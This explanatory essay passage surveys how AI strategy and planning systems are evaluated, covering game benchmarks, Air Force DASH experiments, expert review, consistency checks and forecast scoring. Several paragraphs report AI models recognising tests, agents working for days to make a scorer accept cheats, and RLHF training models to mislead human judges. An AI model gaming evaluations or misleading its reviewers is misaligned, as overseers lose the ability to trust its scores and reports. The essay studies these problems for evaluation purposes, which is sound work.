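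The contestants included small language models, which wrote their moves as free text or picked from a numbered list of legal moves. Two other contestants were decision models, a newer type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. For comparison, Lucca wrote several programs that use no model. One moves at random, one follows a few lines of fixed priorities, and one searches ahead for about 60 milliseconds a move.

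| Player | Wins against random moves | Wins against the priority list |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 100% | 95% |
| Nimble (decision model) | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini (decision model) | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 8B, legal moves only | 10% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, legal moves only | 2% | 0% |
| Either language model, free text | 0% | 0% |

The search program played 200 games in each pairing and the others played 50. When the language models wrote their moves in free text, about 98% were invalid. Choosing from the list removed the invalid moves, and Lucca had expected models restricted in this way to beat the random player, but they lost to it. They seem to have lost partly because they ended their turns too early. Against the random player, they took fewer than one action per turn before ending it, while the random player took 2.8. Lucca suspected that the order of the list might have caused this,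 since "end turn" always came last. But when he shuffled the options for two similar models, they still failed to beat the random player.

Pre-registration made the wrong prediction hard to hide, but it didn't keep Lucca from stopping one additional batch early and then extending only some of its pairings. He recorded both decisions, and neither affects the table.

Testing on a new game guards against the possibility that a good score comes from remembering the game's openings, positions or published advice. Novelty matters less for poor results, because memory can't explain why a model lost to random moves. That finding would have been almost as striking in an old game. A model can also still draw on general knowledge of the genre, since hexfolk borrows from the board game Catan and the computer game The Battle of Polytopia. Novelty doesn't make one small game representative of others either.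 Combat in hexfolk involves no chance, and the map hides nothing, so the game can't test how well a model guesses what an enemy is concealing. No frontier model took part, so the results don't show how the strongest systems would play.

### Questions from wargame records

Records of past wargames offer more realistic material than an invented game. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,208 questions from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles between people and AI programs. The questions cover reading the situation on the map, understanding the opponent, and making a plan. About 150 people from professional colleges and universities also took part, ranging from beginners to national-level players and military instructors.

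| Skill | Questions | Human scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | 424 | 79.9 | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
| Understanding the opponent | 420 | 77.9 to 85.7, by group | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Making a plan | 364 | 45.0 to 92.3, by group | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps can't be used to judge current systems, but the design is of more lasting interest. Questions about the map, such as which side has more forces, have answers that anyone can check. Some questions about the opponent describe its attitude to risk and reward and then offer a choice of likely next moves.

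Plans have no such answer key, so another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, graded them for qualities such as factual correctness, logic and clarity, with a bonus for originality and a comparison with reference answers. A high score therefore reflects the grader's assessment and doesn't show that the plan would have won. Another reason for caution is that a Qwen 2.5 model was also among the contestants. The recorded battle can't show whether a model's plan would have worked, because it contains only the result of the plan the player chose.

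Yin and colleagues also had an agent built on a language model play 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration programs. Averaged over the scenarios, it won 63% of its games against the blue program but only 19% against the red one. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red, which averages to 50%, although an opponent that could choose its side would have won every game.

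### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set is most useful the first time. Afterwards, its questions may leak into training data. Suppose a model's real success rate is 70%, but it has seen 40 of the 200 test scenarios and remembers how to handle them all. Its expected score is then

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Evaluators can look for leakage by writing new scenarios of the same kind and comparing the scores. If the old scenarios are no easier than the new ones, the difference estimates how much leakage inflated the old scores. Opponents can leak too. Melting Pot is open-source, so developers could train against its bots even though the protocol forbids it. Hexfolk's code is also public, and although anyone can generate fresh maps, a model trained next year may have learned the rules. Instructors who test officers' judgement likewise need planning problems that the officers haven't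 seen.

Reusing a test set can make its scores unreliable even if nobody trains on it. If developers try many versions of a strategy on the same set and keep the highest-scoring one, the winner's score will be too high, as with the 1,000 simulated patrol schedules. To cover 1,000 versions at once with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin for 200 scenarios grows from ±9.6 to ±16.3 points. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one set and testing it once on another. Lucca's separate seeds and Concordia's two phases both serve this purpose.

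Unlike a patrol schedule, a general-purpose AI system may recognise a test or work out how to fool its scoring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an Anthropic model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. It had reasoned the same way in an earlier incident where the people were real. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a later summary, Greenblatt (2026) described agents working for days to make a test's scorer accept cheats.

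Recognition breaks the sampling argument because being in a test becomes part of the situation, and real use never includes it. Suppose a system recognises 60% of test scenarios and succeeds in 98% of those, but succeeds in only 78% of the scenarios it takes for real. Its test score is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 78% = 90%

In real use, the system would succeed 78% of the time, provided it never misclassified real use as a test. Testing it on more scenarios of the same kind would still give a success rate of 90%, with a narrower margin of error. To find the 78% rate, evaluators need scenarios that the system can't distinguish from real use, or results from real use.

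## Review by human experts

Test scenarios are useful only if there is a way to score the strategy's choices, and for many plans there isn't. Organisations therefore ask experienced people to read a plan and judge it before anyone acts on it, whereas an umpire in a wargame rules on what each move achieved.

A reviewer may be answering any of three questions:

- Is the plan feasible? The aircraft need enough fuel to reach the target, for example, and the weapons have to work in the forecast weather.
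- Is it sound? A sound plan serves the commander's aim, takes reasonable risks and leaves a way out if something fails.
- Will it beat this opponent?

Experts can settle most questions about a plan's feasibility with facts, and they use professional judgement to decide whether it is sound. Whether it will win depends on what the opponent does, so a feasible and sound plan can still lose. For example, a strike plan that sends bombers along the route furthest from every known missile battery is feasible and sound, but an enemy who expects competent planning would hide a battery there.

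Reviewers also tend to see one plan at a time, which makes it hard to judge a strategy that involves chance. A checkpoint on the north road looks fine in one Tuesday's plan, but putting one there every Tuesday is a weakness because it is predictable.

Panels are often small. For *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated answers from three AI models to five questions about tactics for two fighters against one. The scale ran from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). On the question about the main advantage of flying as a pair, two models averaged 4.67 and the other 4.00. The published averages and spreads can only come from ratings of 5, 5 and 4 for each of the first two models and 5, 4 and 3 for the other, so the gap comes from a total of two rating points. The system's knowledge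 came from a chapter of a published manual, so high ratings are good evidence that it can explain textbook tactics, but nobody flew those tactics against an opponent.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build AI tools that match weapons to targets.

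In Air Force tests, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

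In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the tools' error rates were similar to those of human planners. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and he said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%.

A tool can produce more solutions than experts have time to review. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output. If 30% of the solutions were invalid, more than 1,800 would contain a mistake. In practice a commander would look only at the few the tool ranked highest, so the share of valid solutions among those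 few matters more than the share overall.

### 97% against 48%

The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were broader. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best AI tool.

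Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave people an hour to solve them and kept them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants normally work with classified data on real equipment, but the experiment used unclassified approximations. Both the people and the tools received about 20 pages of background, which people sometimes forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

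The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced staff plan in their own field, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* notes that the group included both senior and junior people. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the top score makes a result look better than it is, as it did with the thousand patrol schedules. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the newer tools would avoid DASH-2's mistake with the infrared weapon.

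Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, 67% of plans would have no errors.

### Who decided that a plan was valid

The accounts of DASH-3 don't explain how the Air Force judged validity, who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from people. For DASH-2, the request for proposals published on BidNet Direct lists decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as the criteria. In a forerunner experiment in 2024, battle managers and operators examined each team's solutions during the last two days, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. DASH-3 probably also relied at least partly on expert judgement, though software may have checked some of the facts.

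If judges reject only the plans in which they notice a flaw, the score depends on how many flaws they notice. A 3% rejection rate would mean that 3% of the plans were flawed if judges caught every flaw, but 15% if they caught only one in five. Organisers could estimate the catch rate by planting plans with known errors among the real ones. If judges caught 14 out of 20 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 70%, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot as natural ones.

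"Viable and tactically valid" covers feasibility and soundness. DASH-2 used a generic red-versus-blue scenario, so the plans had a nominal enemy, but no account of either experiment describes anyone playing that enemy and trying to defeat the plans. The results can't show whether the AI's plans would have won more often than the human ones.

The programme has since turned to harder problems. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment whose scenarios came from the unit's own veteran operators. Ohlund says the experiment focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real strategy, but they make "percentage valid" a less useful measure, because every option gives something up and reviewers have to decide which trade-off is best against a particular opponent.

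### When to trust an expert's instinct

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen and the person has practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. They also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

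Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and opponents usually punish a bad move within minutes. An anaesthetist also sees the effect of a dose almost at once. A radiologist may work with equally regular patterns but never learn which diagnoses were wrong.

Military strategy is a much less regular environment, partly because opponents look for regularities and break them. An officer who has learned that a certain kind of attack usually comes at dawn will be wrong once the enemy notices the pattern and changes it. Feedback is also rare. Suppose an officer sees ten plans tested in a career, five bold ones with a 60% chance of success each and five cautious ones with a 40% chance each. There is a 37% chance that the cautious plans will succeed at least as often as the bold ones. The officer could then easily learn the wrong lesson, and would probably still feel experienced.

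Much of the same officer's knowledge may still be reliable. Fuel use, loading times and the effect of cloud on a sensor follow regular patterns, and training flights provide feedback on them every week. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can be experts in some parts of their job and not in others. A reviewer's opinion on feasibility therefore deserves more trust than their opinion on whether the enemy will give up.

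Predicting what an enemy will do is as much a political forecast as a military one, and Philip Tetlock collected the best-known evidence on how well experts make political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 80,000 probability estimates by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

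Tetlock's experts were more accurate about the near future, and their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A reviewer predicting tomorrow's air battle may therefore do better than one predicting how a war will end. Tetlock tested forecasts of events rather than comparisons between plans, and an expert might rank two plans correctly while misjudging the chances of both. But that would be hard to confirm in most strategic settings, because only one of the plans will be carried out.

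### When the player is better than the judge

Even a competent expert can give a stronger player a bad score. Take an expert who picks the right one of two options 80% of the time, and score a player by how often it agrees with the expert. A perfect player is always right, so it agrees whenever the expert is right and disagrees whenever the expert is wrong. Its score is 80%. If a player is right with probability p, the expert with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

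agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

| Player | Actual accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Very good, independent errors | 95% | 77% |
| As good as the expert, independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Exact copy of the expert | 80% | 100% |

A copy of the expert gets the best score, although it is no better than the expert. Training a system to raise this score would teach it to imitate the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

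Giving the expert a veto has a similar drawback. The very good player and the expert disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the player is right in 19 of those 23. If the expert overrules the player every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. A larger panel helps if its members make different mistakes. The majority of five independent experts who are each 80% accurate would be right 94% of the time. But officers who attended the same staff college may well make the same mistakes, and then the panel would be little better than a single officer.

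AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol is the standard example of a good move that looked wrong. DeepMind said that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that the move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only the machine had. A test based on agreement with professionals would have marked it as an error.

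An odd-looking move may also just be bad. Two games later, AlphaGo answered Lee's unexpected 78th move with several moves that again puzzled the commentators. This time the moves were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. Reviewers can also approve of a strategy that has a serious flaw. Go experts had studied KataGo's play without noticing its weakness to the ring attack.

### Accuracy without an answer key

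Imperfect judges can sometimes still prove that a system is better than they are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how to do this for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into a fixed set of categories. Their method compares two numbers:

average expert's accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement between experts)

model's accuracy ≥ L = how often the model agrees with the panel's combined answer

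If L is greater than U, the model must be more accurate than the average expert, even though nobody knows the right answers.

The square root comes from the fact that two experts always agree when both are right. If each is independently right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases, so they agree at least that often. Experts who agree 64% of the time therefore can't be right more than 80% of the time on average. This assumes that an expert is at least as likely as usual to be right on a case that another expert got right, which is normally true because some cases are easier than others.

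The bound for the model assumes instead that when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Agreement with a flawed panel then understates the model's accuracy, because the panel marks the model's correct answers wrong more often than it marks a shared mistake right.

Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. On average, workers named the most common shape correctly 54% of the time. This rose to 59% on pictures that another worker had got right, as the first assumption requires. The second assumption also held.

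They then applied the method to 10,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The strict version of U counts each person as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises it to 0.904. Leaving out those self-comparisons gives 0.879, an approximation that improves with more judges. The language model SemBERT had an L of 0.919, above both.

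Because L and U are estimated from a sample, Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score. They split the margin between L and U into an allowance for error in each, then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that either error exceeds its allowance. Using the approximate bound, they were 99.99% confident that SemBERT beat the average person. The same formula gives only about 71% with the strict bound, so with five judges the conclusion depends heavily on the approximation.

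The method can fail if the model has learned the panel's mistakes. For example, if 20% of cases contain a trap that each expert independently has a 60% chance of falling for, and every expert gets the other cases right, the average expert is right 88% of the time. A large panel that decides by majority vote falls for every trap and is right only 80% of the time. A model trained to copy the panel has an L of 100%, while U is about 95%, so the method would certify the model as superhuman even though it is less accurate than the average expert.

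The paper recommends collecting a small set of true answers to check the method's assumptions. Biopsies could provide these for a medical classifier, but nothing equivalent exists for war plans. The method also needs a fixed list of options with one right answer, and choosing a course of action rarely takes that form. It might work for narrow parts of planning, such as deciding whether a particular weapon can destroy a particular target.

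### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Experts who are weaker than a system may be able to learn from it and become better judges. Schut and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely through self-play:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that could explain its plans, which they called concepts.
2. They kept concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
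3. They tested whether another AI could learn each concept from examples, and dropped those it couldn't.
4. They turned the rest into chess puzzles.

Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

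| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 out of 52, so after the lesson they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, luck would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. There was no control group, so the scores may have improved because the later puzzles were easier or because the grandmasters had got used to the format.

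The grandmasters' written comments are better evidence that they had learned something than their scores alone. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the enemy king, so the extra move was useful even though it looks wasted. In one line of play, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained why it worked.

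The lessons didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suspect that these players fell back on familiar strategies. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, so it would also rise if a player had only learned to imitate it.

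The grandmasters could check AlphaZero's reasoning because chess has exact rules. They could play through the moves, try other replies and see whether White was better. An AI that recommends a war plan can also show the sequence of events it predicts, but an officer can't check that sequence in the same way. The enemy reactions come from a model, so an officer who studies them carefully may learn only the model's assumptions.

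### Reviewers with AI assistance

Another AI can help a reviewer by pointing out possible flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes invented problems, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

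In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had read it and could quote from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. These judges lacked information rather than ability, and a program verified the quotations for them. In a debate about strategy, nobody could verify claims about what an enemy will do next month.

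AI help can also make a reviewer worse if the AI has learned to be convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers. The training made the answers more persuasive but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

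This is a concern for planning tools that explain their own recommendations. In DASH-2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. The request for proposals also listed operator confidence as a metric. Confidence is useful only if it is higher for good plans than for bad ones. Organisers could test this by giving operators convincing explanations for plans that the organisers know are flawed.

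The Air Force's later experiments have given reviewers more to check. In May 2026 it connected three kinds of AI tool, which identified objects, matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and generated courses of action. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Ohlund described a large gain in speed but said the analysis was still under way. If a tool early in the chain misidentifies an object, the later tools may produce a reasonable plan for the wrong target, and a reviewer who sees only the final plan could easily approve it.

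An AI critic helps most when a person can check its warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are flawed, and the critic flags 8 of those along with 18 of the 90 good ones. Fewer than a third of its 26 warnings are then real. If the critic warns that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud, the reviewer can check the forecast in a minute. But if it warns that the enemy will see through a feint, the reviewer has nothing to look up and must again rely on their own judgement of the enemy.

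## Checking a strategy for contradictions and scoring its forecasts

A reviewer who can't tell whether a stronger player's answer is right may still notice that two of its answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a method in which evaluators ask a system related questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way. For example, a system that gives an army a 60% chance of taking a town by Friday must give it at least a 60% chance of taking the town by the following Sunday. If the second forecast is 50%, evaluators know that at least one of the two is wrong, even without knowing the army's real chances.

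Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that it helps when checking a single output is difficult or expensive. The method needs no opponent, simulator or outcome.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

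- Mirrored position: if White and Black trade positions, the rating for the player to move should stay the same.
- Turned board: without pawns or castling, directions don't matter in chess, so rotating or flipping the board shouldn't change the rating.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change who is winning.
- Recommended move: playing Leela's own best move should hardly change the rating, which already assumes best play.

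Leela examined 400 positions for each rating.

| Check | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

The turned-board check had more chances to fail, because it counted the largest change over seven versions of each board. It also used random positions, while the other checks used positions from master-level games. In one of those games, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate.

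Contradictions became rarer as Leela examined more positions before rating a board. When it examined only one, its rating changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2% of cases. This fell to 0.2% with 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200. But contradictions were more common when a program deliberately searched for them. On rotated boards, a program that repeatedly altered the most contradictory positions found rating changes above 0.75 about nine times as often as random sampling did.

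Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, with its search set so that it played about as well as Leela. Mirroring changed Stockfish's rating by more than 0.1 in 15.3% of positions. The two programs use their scales differently, which exaggerates the gap between their results, but programs of similar strength can still differ a lot in consistency.

The tests showed that a superhuman program can badly misjudge individual positions, and that an amateur can verify these errors. An opponent might not be able to exploit them, though, because they would have to steer the game into one of those rare positions.

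### Forecasts that don't add up

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's forecasts for contradictions. In the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 20 points on 52.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. Another check required forecasts for successive years to move in only one direction when the quantity can only do so, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. GPT-3.5 seriously broke this rule on 42% of the questions, and GPT-4 on 16%. On a harder check with conditional probabilities, GPT-4 failed 58.8% of the time, not much better than GPT-3.5's 68.6%.

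Newer models still contradict themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in separate chats, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions in 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 separate questions about a stock's return on the next day. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, 38.33% of a small rise and 81.67% of one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bought bets on the first two at those prices and sold a bet on the third would gain 3.34 cents per dollar of payout, an average of 1.11 cents for each of the three bets, whatever the stock did.

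This guaranteed profit is also a lower bound on the error. At least one of the three forecasts must be off by 1.11 percentage points or more, because changing each by less than that could not make them consistent. The average profit per dollar bet ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details, even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent.

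*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks. Both checks compared forecasts for outcomes of the same event, and the models probably made those forecasts together. That would fit another of Andrews and Sarkar's results, that the contradictions almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 forecasts in one reply.

### The same crisis in four languages

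A consistency check can also test decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine language models to advise Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. The models chose Alpha's pressure level for the last round, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Whichever country controls more of the resource after that round wins. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins at once. The prompt said nothing about ethics or civilians.

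Touchent used three scenarios, in which Alpha was losing 10% to 55%, level at 30% each, or winning 55% to 10%. Touchent ran each model on each scenario 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often some of the models launched.

| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
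| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Not all of these differences are errors. When Alpha is winning, level 8 also guarantees victory, because Beta can't go above 8 and gains only by choosing a higher level than Alpha. Both choices then achieve the goal in the prompt, so Sonnet's and Gemini's changes are not errors by that standard. When Alpha is losing, only a launch can win. When the two are even, a launch always wins, while level 8 leads to a tie if Beta also chooses 8. Launching is therefore the right answer in these two scenarios, given the prompt's goal.

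An evaluator who objects to destroying a defenceless country would call every launch wrong. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched in 27 of 30 English runs and 13 of 30 Japanese ones, or 40 of 60 in total. At least 20 of those 60 answers must be wrong by any standard that requires the same answer every time, whether that answer is to launch or to hold back. For Sonnet in the level scenario, the minimum is 27 of 60. Being unpredictable has no value here, because Beta can't do anything about a launch. The prompt also stated the same goal in every language, so the difference is hard to justify by arguing that Japanese-speaking leaders are more likely to oppose nuclear weapons.

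Opus had translated the prompts, so the translations might have caused some of the differences. Touchent therefore gave Sonnet the English prompt for the winning scenario and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Translation can't explain that gap, because the prompt was in English both times. The instruction to reason in English also had an effect, since Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs without it.

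GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language, so it nearly passes this check for contradictions, but if launching is wrong, it was wrong in almost every run. The experiment can't show how any of these models would advise a real government, for the same reasons that other crisis games with AI players can't.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The size of the contradiction sets a minimum for the error. Gemini gave forecasts of 60% and 80% for Donbass, so at least one of them was off by 10 points or more.

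Inconsistent estimates may still do no harm. If a commander would act on any chance above 30%, forecasts of 60% and 80% lead to the same decision. Similarly, Leela might rate a position differently from its mirror image and still play the best move in both.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a system can make the same mistake every time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high while its opponent set up the ring attack, and it would probably have been just as high on a mirrored copy of the board.

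A contradiction also proves nothing if the rule behind the check is false, so evaluators have to make sure the rule holds in the setting they are testing. For example, an extra option can't make a player worse off under equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game, because the player can ignore it. But it can in a crisis, where a new missile may provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

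### Removing contradictions without removing errors

Measuring whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate requires forecasts whose results are known. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a planning system gives an 80% chance that the enemy will defend a bridge, 70% that a convoy will arrive within six hours and 90% that a port will stay open. The enemy defends the bridge, the convoy is late and the port stays open. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.18. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

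More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy, although their models' Brier scores differed little, from 0.197 to 0.216. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks on two sets of questions. Failures on one conditional-probability check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set and 0.71 on the other. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link probably exists because more capable models are better at both, so removing contradictions might not improve accuracy.

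Answering 50% to every question, for instance, passes the negation check perfectly. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts on related questions until they agree. It made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but it didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election example to show that removing a contradiction can make a forecast less accurate. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Raising the first forecast to 50% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

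They then tried several repairs on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Asking a language model to reconcile related forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their method trained a model on real outcomes as well as consistency, and let it read the reasoning behind each forecast. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, but left some contradictions. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

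Training on outcomes alone may also reduce contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for accurate forecasts, but not for consistency, came to contradict itself less. Developers who have outcomes can therefore train on them and keep the consistency checks as a separate test. Outcomes are scarce in most strategic settings, so developers will be tempted to train on the checks instead. A low failure rate on those checks would then be weak evidence of accuracy.

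### Scoring the forecasts behind a plan

A war plan may never get a clear result, but it depends on smaller predictions that can be checked, such as what the enemy will do next or how long a river crossing will take. Evaluators can have the system state these predictions as probabilities before the events, then score those whose outcomes become known.

The Brier score, where lower is better, suits this purpose because a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. If it estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are, and a system that chooses its own can improve its average by adding events that are nearly certain. Evaluators should therefore set the questions themselves and compare the system with a simple rule, such as "the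 enemy will do what it did yesterday".

Acting on a forecast can also change the result. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance of an attack at dawn, the commander sends reinforcements, and the enemy calls off the attack. The forecast gets a poor score of 0.64, though it may have been right when the system made it and may have saved the position.

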